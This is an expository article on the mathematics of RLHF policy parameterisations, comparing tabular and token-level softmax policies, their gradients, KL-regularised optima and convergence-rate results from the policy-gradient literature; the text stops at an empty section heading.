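# Autoregressive softmax policies in RLHF and why the parameterisation matters for optimisation theory

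## How next-token scores define a policy that RLHF can train

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes those probabilities after the network has learned to imitate text. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to score answers in line with the comparisons, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers use RLHF to train for qualities such as helpfulness or safety, which are hard to specify with rules or examples. Researchers call the language model a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

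The algorithm changes the policy by adjusting trainable numbers called parameters. A fixed formula, the parameterisation, turns these into probabilities. Large language models have billions of parameters, and the probability of most answers depends on nearly all of them. Much of the theory of RLHF training concerns simpler formulas, the simplest of which has one parameter for every possible answer. Two formulas can express the same probabilities and still respond differently to training, so a theorem about how fast training progresses, or whether it reaches the best policy, can hold for one parameterisation and may fail for another.

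### From tokens to whole outputs

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a finite vocabulary. The prompt $x$ is a sequence of tokens, and so is the output $y=(y_1,\dots,y_L)$. At each step the network $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, takes in the prefix, meaning the prompt together with the tokens generated so far, and computes one real number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

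$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_v=\frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u)}.$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits $\ln 3$, $\ln 4$ and $\ln 5$, the exponentials are 3, 4 and 5. Their sum is 12, so the probabilities are 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12.

To generate text, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and computes new logits. The probability of a whole output is therefore the product of its next-token probabilities:

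$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x,y_{<l})\big)_{y_l},$$

where $y_{<l}$ denotes the tokens before position $l$. If an output has three tokens with next-token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its own probability is 0.09. Real outputs differ in length; Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give them all the same length $L$ by filling up the shorter ones with a dedicated token. With a vocabulary of $K$ tokens there are then $K^L$ possible outputs for each prompt. For 50,000 tokens and a length of 100 that is about $10^{470}$.

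### Four classes of policy

The product formula above, with any differentiable function as $f_\theta$, defines the general autoregressive policy. This class includes actual language models, so a theorem about it applies to them if the theorem's other assumptions hold. However, little is known in advance about $f_\theta$, which makes it hard to prove that training succeeds.

A linear softmax policy uses no network. Each pair of prompt and output has a fixed feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ of dimension $d$, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the parameters. A single softmax over whole outputs turns the logits into probabilities. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) study this construction as log-linear policies in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, with general states and actions in place of prompts and outputs. If $d$ is much smaller than the number of outputs, the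 class may not contain the best policy, and training can at most find the best policy the features allow.

A tabular policy has a separate free logit for each pair of prompt and output. It is a linear softmax policy in which each pair has its own one-hot feature vector. The token-level tabular policy still computes an output's probability as a product of next-token probabilities, but it replaces the network with a table that has a free logit for each prefix and next token.

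| Policy | Formula for $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | Number of parameters | What different outputs share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General autoregressive | $\prod_l \mathrm{softmax}(f_\theta(x,y_{<l}))_{y_l}$ | the weights of the network | potentially every weight |
| Linear softmax | $\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y))\,/\,\sum_{y'}\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y'))$ | $d$ | all parameters, to the degree that their features overlap |
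| Tabular | $\exp(\theta_{x,y})\,/\,\sum_{y'}\exp(\theta_{x,y'})$ | $K^L$ per prompt | nothing |
| Token-level tabular | $\prod_l \mathrm{softmax}(\theta_{x,y_{<l}})_{y_l}$ | $K+K^2+\dots+K^L$ per prompt | the logits at the prefixes they have in common |

With two tokens and outputs of length two, the tabular policy has four logits per prompt and the token-level table has six, two for the first token and two for the second token after each possible first token. Both can express any distribution that gives every output a positive probability, but their updates have different effects. Raising a first-token logit in the token-level table makes every output that begins with that token more probable, whereas raising a logit in the tabular policy makes a single output more probable and scales all the others down by the same factor.

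Razin and colleagues describe the tabular policy as a special case of the general autoregressive one, although the tabular policy has no tokens in it. The two match if $f_\theta$ gives each possible next token a logit equal to the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits of all outputs that continue the prefix with that token. The product of next-token softmaxes then equals the softmax over whole outputs.

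### The objective and its gradient

RLHF usually starts from a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to reproduce example answers token by token. The result serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The theory assumes a ground truth reward, which encodes what people actually prefer and which no one can evaluate directly. Training uses a proxy reward $r(x,y)$ in its place, computed by the reward model. In the notation of Razin and colleagues both lie between −1 and 1, and the objective is

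$$\phi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

with prompts drawn uniformly from a training set. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own outputs of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they drift apart. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point, in the hope of preserving what the model learned earlier.

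To increase the objective one needs its gradient, the vector of its derivatives with respect to the parameters. For one prompt, write $V(x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$ for the expected reward. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, hence

$$\nabla V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

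The vector $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the score function: it points in the direction in which the parameters have to move for output $y$ to become more probable. Its average under the policy is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. One may therefore subtract the same constant from every reward without changing the gradient, and the customary choice is $V(x)$ itself:

$$\nabla V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad A(x,y)=r(x,y)-V(x).$$

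The quantity $A$ is the advantage. Each output with a reward above the policy's current average contributes a term that raises its own probability, and each output below the average contributes one that lowers it. Agarwal and colleagues note that the version with the advantage fails for the direct parameterisation, where the parameters are the probabilities themselves, because nothing in that formula forces them to sum to one. The KL penalty enters the same expression by replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)-\lambda\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$.

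No one can sum over $10^{470}$ outputs, so practical algorithms draw a few outputs per prompt and average over them. The simplest common algorithm, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), estimates the advantage of each output as its reward minus the mean reward of the others. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four outputs earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO assigns advantages of 1 and three times −1/3, while GRPO assigns about 1.73 and three times −0.58. The two sets are proportional, but the factor between them depends on the spread of rewards for that prompt, so GRPO weights prompts relative to one another differently from the true gradient of the expected reward.

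PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adds a brake. It samples from a frozen copy of the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, takes several update steps on the same samples, and multiplies each advantage by the ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)$. The quantity to maximise is the average of

$$\min\big\{\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\delta,1+\delta)\,A\big\},$$

where the clip function confines the ratio to a narrow band around one. Once an output with positive advantage has become more than a factor $1+\delta$ more probable, it contributes no further gradient, and likewise for an output with negative advantage that has fallen below $1-\delta$. Implementations of PPO commonly estimate the advantage with the help of an additional network that predicts rewards. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, bound the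 gap between the PPO gradient and $\nabla V(x)$ by a multiple of the distance between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. At the start of each round the two policies coincide and the gap is zero. This is the main reason why theorems about the plain gradient bear on PPO at all.

### One action or many

The formulas so far treat the whole output as a single action. Given a prompt, the policy picks one of $K^L$ outputs and receives a reward, and the episode ends. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a bandit problem. Razin and colleagues adopt this one-step view in their 2023 paper, but mention the alternative of treating generation as a sequence of $L$ decisions with zero reward until the last. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) uses the sequential view, with the prefix as the state and the next token as the action. PPO's ratio then compares the probabilities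 of single tokens.

The exact gradient is the same whether one treats the whole output or each token as an action. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score function of an output is the sum of the score functions of its tokens. The average gradient also stays the same if each token gets its own advantage, defined as the expected final reward after that token minus the expected final reward before it. The choice does affect the algorithms used in practice. Clipping one ratio for the whole output is a different operation from clipping $L$ separate ratios, and a sampled token-level advantage is noisier or more biased depending on how one estimates it.

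The two descriptions also lead to different comparisons with older theory. Agarwal and colleagues show that gradients can shrink exponentially with the number of steps in a chain of states where only the far end carries a reward. Razin and colleagues set that result aside for language models, arguing that the task has one step and the rewards are not sparse. The second reason is the important one. Treating $L$ decisions as one leaves the gradient unchanged, but it helps that a reward model scores every complete output rather than just a single rare one. Formulas from the general theory also need adjustment before they apply to text. Agarwal and colleagues discount future rewards by a factor $\gamma<1$ per step, and their bounds contain powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$. These become infinite at $\gamma=1$, the value for a reward that arrives undiscounted at the end of a text.

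### The derivative of softmax

All four classes contain a softmax, and its derivative explains much of how they behave in training. The logarithm of a softmax probability is

$$\log p(v)=z_v-\log\sum_u\exp(z_u).$$

Differentiate with respect to the logit $z_w$. The first term gives 1 if $w=v$ and 0 otherwise. The second gives $\exp(z_w)/\sum_u\exp(z_u)$, which is $p(w)$. Collected into a vector,

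$$\nabla_z\log p(v)=e_v-p,$$

where $e_v$ has a 1 at position $v$ and zeros elsewhere, and $p$ is the vector of all probabilities. A step in this direction raises the logit of $v$ by an amount proportional to $1-p(v)$ and lowers each of the others in proportion to its current probability.

Inserting this into the policy gradient for a tabular policy gives the formula that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use for problems with a single state:

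$$\frac{\partial V(x)}{\partial\theta_{x,y}}=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,A(x,y).$$

Each derivative multiplies the output's advantage by its probability. For three outputs with the probabilities 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12 from before, and rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the expected reward is about 0.592 and the derivatives are about 0.1021, 0.1028 and −0.2049. The second-best output has a slightly larger derivative than the best one because the policy currently produces it more often.

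For the token-level table, the expression is also multiplied by the probability that generation reaches the prefix, and it uses the token's advantage. The score function of a linear softmax policy is $\phi(x,y)$ minus the average feature vector under the policy, so its gradient is the covariance between reward and features. In a neural network, the chain rule passes $e_v-p$ back through the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and an update for one prefix also changes the logits at others.

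Adding the same constant $c$ to all logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^c$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. The policy at a prefix therefore depends only on $K-1$ differences between the $K$ logits. For the same reason, the entries of the derivative $e_v-p$ sum to zero, as do the three numbers in the example, so gradient ascent on a table of logits does not change their sum.

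A softmax policy with finite logits cannot give one token probability 1 and the rest probability 0, because the ratio of any two probabilities, $p(v)/p(u)=\exp(z_v-z_u)$, is finite and positive. Even with a gap of 10 between two logits, the less likely token is about 0.005 per cent as probable as the other. If training maximises only reward and a single output is best, the optimal policy always produces that output, and training can approach this policy only by sending parameters to infinity. Agarwal and colleagues identify this as a central difficulty in their convergence proof, along with the near-zero gradient around deterministic policies, including bad ones. A KL penalty with weight $\lambda>0$ removes the first difficulty, because the best tabular policy then has finite logits, equal to those of the reference policy plus $r(x,y)/\lambda$.

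### Two losses with different shapes

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a target token $v$ is $-\log p(v)$. Its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the logits is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$. In any direction $u$ the curvature is $\sum_i p_iu_i^2-(\sum_i p_iu_i)^2$, which is the variance of $u_i$ for $i\sim p$. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in the logits. Every local minimum is therefore global, and any step in logit space that lowers the loss raises the target's probability.

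RLHF maximises expected reward, which would have to be concave to offer the same assurance. Mei and colleagues give a counterexample with the three rewards above. Expected reward is 2/3 at logits $(0,0,0)$ and 0.518 at $(\ln 9,\ln 16,\ln 25)$. At the midpoint, $(\ln 3,\ln 4,\ln 5)$, a concave function would be at least the average of these two values, about 0.5923, but expected reward is about 0.5917. The gap is small, but expected reward is non-concave whenever two outputs differ in reward. This is because a concave function over all real logits that never falls below some fixed level must be constant, and expected reward never falls below the smallest reward. Adding the KL penalty of a tabular policy does not restore concavity, because that penalty is also bounded.

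*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* attributes part of the instability of reinforcement learning on language models to negative curvature in the PPO loss. For a sampled token with positive advantage, the curvature has the sign of the variance just described minus $(u_k-\bar u)^2$, where $u_k$ is the entry for the sampled token and $\bar u$ the mean under $p$. It is therefore negative in every direction where $u_k$ lies more than one standard deviation from the mean. The paper's argument needs the logits to respond almost linearly to the weights, since convexity in the logits does not guarantee convexity in the parameters of a network. As evidence, the paper reports that 4,000 steps of PPO moved the weights of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, by less than 0.05 per cent of their norm. It concedes that so small a movement does not guarantee linearity, and that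 noise in the advantage estimates and other factors also contribute to instability. Gradient ascent can still succeed on a non-concave objective, but the standard theorems of convex optimisation do not apply, so a proof of success has to exploit the structure of a particular parameterisation. This is why so many authors work with tables.

### Exact gradients in continuous time

The theorems usually idealise the training procedure as well as the policy. Razin and colleagues replace the sequence of update steps with gradient flow,

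$$\frac{d\theta(t)}{dt}=\nabla\phi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(\theta(t)),\qquad \theta(0)=\theta_{\mathrm{ref}},$$

the limit of gradient ascent as the steps become very small. They justify it by the small learning rates that RLHF uses in practice. In this limit the parameters follow a smooth curve, the objective never decreases along it, and "how long does training take" becomes a question about the time $t$. They also assume that the gradient is exact, which separates difficulties that lie in the objective from those that come from sampling.

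This idealisation leaves out much of RLHF in practice. With exact gradients, an output of probability one in a million contributes a little to every update. An algorithm that draws eight outputs per prompt will almost never sample it, but when it does, the output contributes a lot to that update. The idealisation also leaves out the overshooting that finite steps can cause, PPO's clipping, and Adam, the usual optimiser for RLHF, which rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients.

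These omissions weaken some theorems more than others. If training is slow even with the exact gradient, sampling noise cannot be the cause, and the obstacle lies in the objective or the parameterisation. A proof that exact gradients reach the best policy is a weaker guide to practice because, in the chain example of Agarwal and colleagues, random exploration almost never reaches the reward, and when it doesn't, the sampled gradient is zero.

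## Why two sets of logits for one policy give different gradients

A gradient step on the tabular policy produces a different policy than a gradient step on the token-level table, even when both start from the same distribution. An example with four outputs is small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose there is one prompt, the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every output has length two. All logits start at zero, so aa, ab, ba and bb each have probability 1/4 under either table. The output aa has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, with no KL penalty for now. The expected reward is $V=1/4$, so the advantage is 3/4 for aa and −1/4 for each of the other three.

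### One logit per output

In the tabular policy, the derivative with respect to each logit is the response's probability times its advantage, which is $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac3{16}$ for aa and $\tfrac14\cdot(-\tfrac14)=-\tfrac1{16}$ for each of the others. Under gradient flow, the logits change at these rates.

To get the rates for the log-probabilities, subtract the speed of the normalising term $\log\sum_z\exp(\theta_z)$, which is the average speed of the logits, weighted by probability:

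$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac3{16}-\tfrac1{16}-\tfrac1{16}-\tfrac1{16}\right)=0.$$

The log-probability of aa, the rewarded output, therefore rises at rate 3/16, while those of ab, ba and bb each fall at rate 1/16.

### One logit per prefix and next token

The six logits of the token-level table form three rows: the root row for the first token, a row for the token after a, and a row for the token after b. The derivative with respect to each logit is the probability of reaching its row, times the probability of its token in that row, times the token's advantage.

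At the root, the expected reward is 1/2 if the first token is a and 0 if it is b. Subtracting $V=1/4$ gives advantages of 1/4 and −1/4. Generation always reaches the root and each token has probability 1/2, so the derivatives are 1/8 and −1/8.

Generation reaches the row after $a$ with probability 1/2, and the expected reward there is 1/2. Choosing $a$ again raises the expected reward to 1 and choosing $b$ lowers it to 0, so the advantages are 1/2 and −1/2. Multiplying the probability of reaching the row, the probability of the token and its advantage gives a derivative of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac18$ for $a$ and −1/8 for $b$. In the row after $b$, both derivatives are zero because the reward is 0 whatever follows.

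In each row the average speed is again zero, and the log-probability of a token changes as fast as its logit. Adding up the two tokens of each output gives

$$\text{aa}:\ \tfrac18+\tfrac18=\tfrac14,\qquad \text{ab}:\ \tfrac18-\tfrac18=0,\qquad \text{ba}:\ -\tfrac18+0=-\tfrac18,\qquad \text{bb}:\ -\tfrac18+0=-\tfrac18.$$

The output ab has zero reward, but to first order its probability does not change. Because ab shares its first token with aa, the update to the root row raises its probability, and the update to the row after a lowers it by the same amount. With a step of finite size, the two effects do not cancel exactly. At a learning rate of 1, the probability of ab falls from 0.25 to 0.246, while those of ba and bb fall to 0.219.

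### What a learning rate can change

Multiplying the tabular gradient by 4/3 makes aa rise at 1/4, as in the token-level table, but the other three outputs, including ab and ba, then fall at 1/12 each. A learning rate multiplies all four rates by the same number, so it cannot keep ab constant while ba falls.

If each row of the token-level table has its own learning rate, halving the rate at the root reproduces the tabular rates exactly, but only at the uniform policy. The correct factor changes as soon as aa is more probable than ab.

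The difference also persists through training. Under gradient flow, the token-level table keeps the probability of a at the root equal to the probability of a after a, and the row after b never moves. When both of those probabilities have reached 0.9, the expected reward is 0.81. The tabular policy passes through the same expected reward with a different distribution:

| | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
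| Initial rate of the log-probability, tabular | 3/16 | −1/16 | −1/16 | −1/16 |
| Initial rate of the log-probability, token-level | 1/4 | 0 | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| Probability at expected reward 0.81, tabular | 0.81 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Probability at expected reward 0.81, token-level | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The expected reward $V$ grows at a rate of $\tfrac43V^2(1-V)^2$ with the tabular policy and $4V^2(1-\sqrt V)^2$ with the token-level table. The token-level rate is a third higher at the start, but is lower once $V$ passes about 0.54.

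Practitioners make this kind of choice whenever they pick a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) uses nearly the same example, with two-letter words made from a and b. A coarse tokenizer that treats each word as one token has a single row of four logits, while a fine one that splits words into letters has the three rows above. The paper considers updates from a single sampled word rather than the exact gradient. If the policy starts uniform and the sample is ab with a negative advantage, the coarse table makes the other three words more probable by the same factor. The fine table makes ba and bb more probable but leaves the probability of aa unchanged to first order, because the penalty on ab also makes a less probable as the first letter.

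### The inner product of score functions

A single formula covers both calculations. Under gradient flow the parameters move along $\nabla V=\sum_z p(z)A(z)\,s(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the current probability of output $z$ and $s(z)=\nabla\log p(z)$ is its score function. By the chain rule, the log-probability of $y$ changes at the rate given by the inner product of $s(y)$ with the velocity of the parameters:

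$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p(y)=\sum_z p(z)\,A(z)\,\big\langle s(y),s(z)\big\rangle .$$

The factor $p(z)A(z)$ is the same for any two parameterisations of one policy, because it depends only on the current distribution and the rewards. The inner product can differ, because it depends on how the parameters produce the distribution. If the inner product is positive, raising the probability of $z$ also raises that of $y$. If it is negative, raising the probability of $z$ lowers that of $y$, and if it is zero, the update due to $z$ does not change the probability of $y$.

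For one softmax row with probabilities $p$, the score function is $e_v-p$, and two entries $v$ and $w$ have the inner product

$$\langle e_v-p,\,e_w-p\rangle=\mathbf 1[v=w]-p_v-p_w+\sum_u p_u^2 .$$

The tabular policy has one such row over whole outputs. In the token-level table an output's score function has a part for each row that the output passes through, so the inner product of two outputs adds up the contributions of the rows they share. At the uniform policy this gives:

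| Pair of outputs | Tabular | Token-level tabular |
|---|---|---|
| An output and itself | 3/4 | 1 |
| Same first token, such as aa and ab | −1/4 | 0 |
| Different first tokens, such as aa and ba | −1/4 | −1/2 |

With the weights $p(z)A(z)$ of 3/16, −1/16, −1/16 and −1/16, the rate for ab in the token-level table is

$$\tfrac3{16}\cdot0-\tfrac1{16}\cdot1-\tfrac1{16}\cdot\left(-\tfrac12\right)-\tfrac1{16}\cdot\left(-\tfrac12\right)=0,$$

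as before.

The contrast between the tables grows with the length of the output. For a uniform policy over 50,000 tokens and outputs of length 100, the scores of two different outputs in the tabular policy have an inner product of minus one divided by the number of outputs, which is practically zero. In the token-level table, the inner product is about 10 for two outputs that share their first ten tokens and then differ, and about 100 for an output with itself. Reinforcing one of the two outputs therefore raises the other's log-probability about a tenth as fast as its own. Real language models are far from uniform, and their more predictable tokens contribute less to the score. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) notes that, in the extreme case, a forced action with probability one contributes nothing.

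Several papers state versions of the rule for particular classes of policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves one for linear softmax policies, in which the logit of $y$ changes at the rate $\sum_z p(z)A(z)\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$. This formula is for the logit rather than the log-probability, so it uses the raw features, whereas the score functions subtract the average feature vector. That subtraction changes how fast each logit moves but not the differences between logits, so the policy is the same. If the feature vectors are orthonormal, only the term $z=y$ remains and the formula becomes the tabular one.

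*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the corresponding statement for neural networks, one prefix at a time. Up to an error of second order in the learning rate, the change in the next-token distribution at a prefix is a sum over all token positions in the sampled outputs. Each term is weighted by the empirical neural tangent kernel, a matrix of gradient inner products. Two outputs can therefore interact even if they share no prefix, and Tomihari's measurements of feature similarity suggest that this happens often.

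With the plain gradient, a unit of movement counts equally in every parameter, so the result depends on the choice of parameters. The natural gradient measures movement by the change in the distribution, which removes the difference between the two tables.

### One optimum in two sets of logits

Now restore the KL penalty and define

$$p^\star(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\lambda)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\exp(r(y')/\lambda).$$

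Solving the first equation for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p}[r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^\star).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $p=p^\star$. The optimum is a distribution, so it is the same for every parameterisation that can express $p^\star$. Both tables can express it, and in both the gradient of the penalised objective is zero only at $p^\star$.

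If the reference policy in the example is uniform and $\lambda=1$, the unnormalised weights of aa, ab, ba and bb are $e$, 1, 1 and 1. Dividing by their sum, about 5.72, gives aa a probability of 0.475 and each of the others 0.175. The output logit of aa is exactly 1 higher than each of the other three, which is the difference in reward divided by $\lambda$.

For next-token logits, one has to add up the weights behind each token. After a, the second tokens have weights $e$ and 1, so the gap between their logits is 1. After b the weights are equal and the gap is 0. At the root, the outputs beginning with a have a total weight of $e+1$ and those beginning with b have a total of 2, so the gap is

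$$\log\frac{e+1}{2}\approx0.62 .$$

The first token receives no reward of its own, but its logits must still differ by 0.62 because they encode the reward that can come after it.

The root gap is $\log\big((e^{1/\lambda}+1)/2\big)$, so how much that future reward counts depends on $\lambda$. Under strong regularisation, a first token is worth roughly the average reward of its continuations. At $\lambda=10$ the gap is 0.051, close to the difference in average reward between the two first tokens, 1/2, divided by 10. Under weak regularisation, a first token is worth nearly the best reward that can follow it. At $\lambda=0.1$ the gap is 9.31, close to $1/\lambda - \log 2$, where 1 is the best reward after token a and $\log 2$ is subtracted because only one of the two continuations earns that reward.

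### From scores on whole outputs to next-token logits

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, give the general version of this calculation. An energy-based model assigns a score to each complete output and applies one softmax to all the scores, so $p^\star$ is such a model, with the score $r(y)/\lambda+\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. The paper converts these scores into next-token logits by working backwards from the end. Write the total score as a sum of contributions $\rho(s,v)$, one for each token $v$ added to a prefix $s$. If the score belongs only to the complete output, all of it can go to the last token. The logits are then

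$$q(s,v)=\begin{cases}\rho(s,v)&\text{if } v \text{ ends the output},\\ \rho(s,v)+\log\sum_u\exp q(sv,u)&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $sv$ is the prefix with $v$ appended. The added term is the soft value of the new prefix: a smoothed maximum over everything that can still follow. Reinforcement learning researchers know this recursion as the soft Bellman equation, and Blondel and colleagues derive it from the chain rule of probability alone. Subtracting the soft value recovers $\rho$ from $q$, so the map is one-to-one.

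The recursion reproduces the numbers above. The uniform reference adds the same constant to every score, so we leave it out. The contributions are then 1 for the second token of aa and 0 everywhere else. The soft value is $\log(e+1)\approx1.31$ after a and $\log2\approx0.69$ after b, a difference of 0.62. If the reference policy is not uniform, the paper shows that the same recursion works for the logits that are added to the reference logits, provided that the soft value averages the exponentials under the reference policy instead of summing them.

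Computing contributions from next-token logits takes a number of operations proportional to the length of the output. Computing the logits from the contributions takes a number that grows exponentially with length, because the first token's logits depend on every possible continuation. Developers therefore cannot compute $p^\star$ directly from a reward model and have to train towards it.

A network also has to represent the result. Blondel and colleagues show that if every logit is within $\varepsilon$ of its exact value, the KL divergence between the resulting policy and $p^\star$ is at most $2T\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the maximum length. They also show that a Transformer can make $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small, but their result requires an embedding dimension that grows with the vocabulary. They concede that the network's next-token logits must both score the current token and account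 for every possible continuation, using only the prefix.

The paper's experiments compare the two descriptions in supervised learning, using synthetic models small enough to sum over all outputs exactly. A Transformer that scored whole outputs and one that produced next-token logits reached the same minimum, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. This is some evidence that the choice of description can matter little in practice. However, both models learned to imitate example outputs, and the equivalence that Blondel and colleagues prove for that task concerns where the minimum lies. It does not imply equal gradients during training, in supervised learning or in RLHF.

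By the recursion, a root logit is the log-sum-exp of the logits of the outputs that begin with its token, so it changes at the average of their rates, weighted by the probability of each continuation. In the first step of the tabular example, without the penalty, the root logit for a rises at a rate of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac3{16}-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac1{16}$ and the root logit for b falls at 1/16. The gap between them grows at a rate of 1/8, whereas under the token-level gradient it grows at 1/4. In the row after a, the gap grows at 1/4 under both gradients.

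## One logit for each output: what convergence theory proves

In the tabular policy, gradient ascent with a learning rate $\eta$ moves each logit by its output's probability times its advantage:

$$\theta_{t+1}(y)=\theta_t(y)+\eta\,\pi_t(y)\,A_t(y).$$

The best output always has a positive advantage, so its logit rises at every step, though very slowly if the policy rarely produces it.

### Convergence without a rate

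Agarwal and colleagues proved that the expected reward from every state nevertheless converges to its maximum under this procedure, whatever the initial logits. Their theorem covers problems with several states. It requires a learning rate of at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$ and a training distribution that starts in every state with positive probability. If each prompt counts as a state and each output as a single action, the second condition means that training must include every prompt.

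Proofs of such theorems usually show that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy. This fails for softmax because the derivative with respect to an output's logit is the derivative with respect to its probability multiplied by that probability, which can be tiny for the best output.

Agarwal and colleagues argue by contradiction. Expected reward never falls during training, so it approaches a limit. Suppose that some action still has a positive advantage in the limit. Since the gradient tends to zero, the probability of that action must also tend to zero, which can only happen if some logits grow without bound. The hard part of the proof is showing that gradient ascent cannot make the logits diverge in this way. The proof does not bound the number of steps, and they conjecture that convergence is exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states.

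### The rate and its hidden constant

For a single prompt, Mei and colleagues obtain a rate from a short inequality. Let $y^\star$ be the best output and $\delta=r(y^\star)-V$ the reward still missing. The entry of the gradient that belongs to $y^\star$ is $\pi(y^\star)\,\delta$, and a vector is at least as long as any of its entries, so

$$\|\nabla V\|\ \ge\ \pi(y^\star)\,\delta .$$

A lower bound of this type, called a Łojasiewicz inequality, guarantees that the gradient is nonzero as long as the gap is nonzero. Mei and colleagues call theirs non-uniform because the factor $\pi(y^\star)$ changes during training.

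They also show that the second derivative of expected reward is at most 5/2 in any direction if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 2/5, each step then raises the expected reward by at least $\|\nabla V\|^2/5$. If $c$ is the lowest probability that the best output ever reaches during training, the two facts combine to

$$\delta_{t+1}\ \le\ \delta_t-\frac{c^2}{5}\,\delta_t^2 .$$

The guaranteed progress is proportional to the square of the gap, so it shrinks as the gap closes. The gap therefore falls at least as fast as a constant multiple of $1/t$. The paper's theorem gives the bound as $1/(c^2t)$, but the lemma behind it only gives $5/(c^2t)$, and the calculations below use the lemma's constant. Under gradient flow, the same reasoning gives $1/(c^2t)$, without the factor of 5.

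The proof that $c$ is positive uses the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues that the probability of the best output tends to one. Since this probability is also never zero, it cannot come arbitrarily close to zero. The proof does not determine how small $c$ is.

From a uniform start one can say more. The best output is then at least as probable as any other and has the largest advantage, so its logit rises fastest and its probability only grows. With $N$ possible outputs, $c=1/N$ and the gap is at most $5N^2/t$. (Mei and colleagues write $K$ for the number of actions, which is the vocabulary size in the notation used here.)

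The $1/t$ rate cannot be improved. Mei and colleagues prove that, for large $t$ and any learning rate up to 1, the gap is at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the best and second-best rewards. An example with two outputs, whose rewards are 1 and 0, shows why. If the better output has probability $p$, the difference between the logits grows at rate $2p(1-p)$ under gradient flow. Near the optimum this rate is about $2(1-p)$, and $1-p$ shrinks exponentially as the logit difference grows. The logit difference therefore grows only logarithmically with time, and the gap, $1-p$, is about $1/(2t)$.

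*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024) extends the upper and lower $1/t$ bounds to any constant learning rate. A larger constant learning rate therefore changes the constants in the bounds but not the $1/t$ decay, whereas an adaptive learning rate can make the error shrink by a constant factor per step. The denominator of the paper's upper bound still contains the square of a small probability, the lowest total probability that the optimal actions reach in any state.

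### Why the probability of the best output matters

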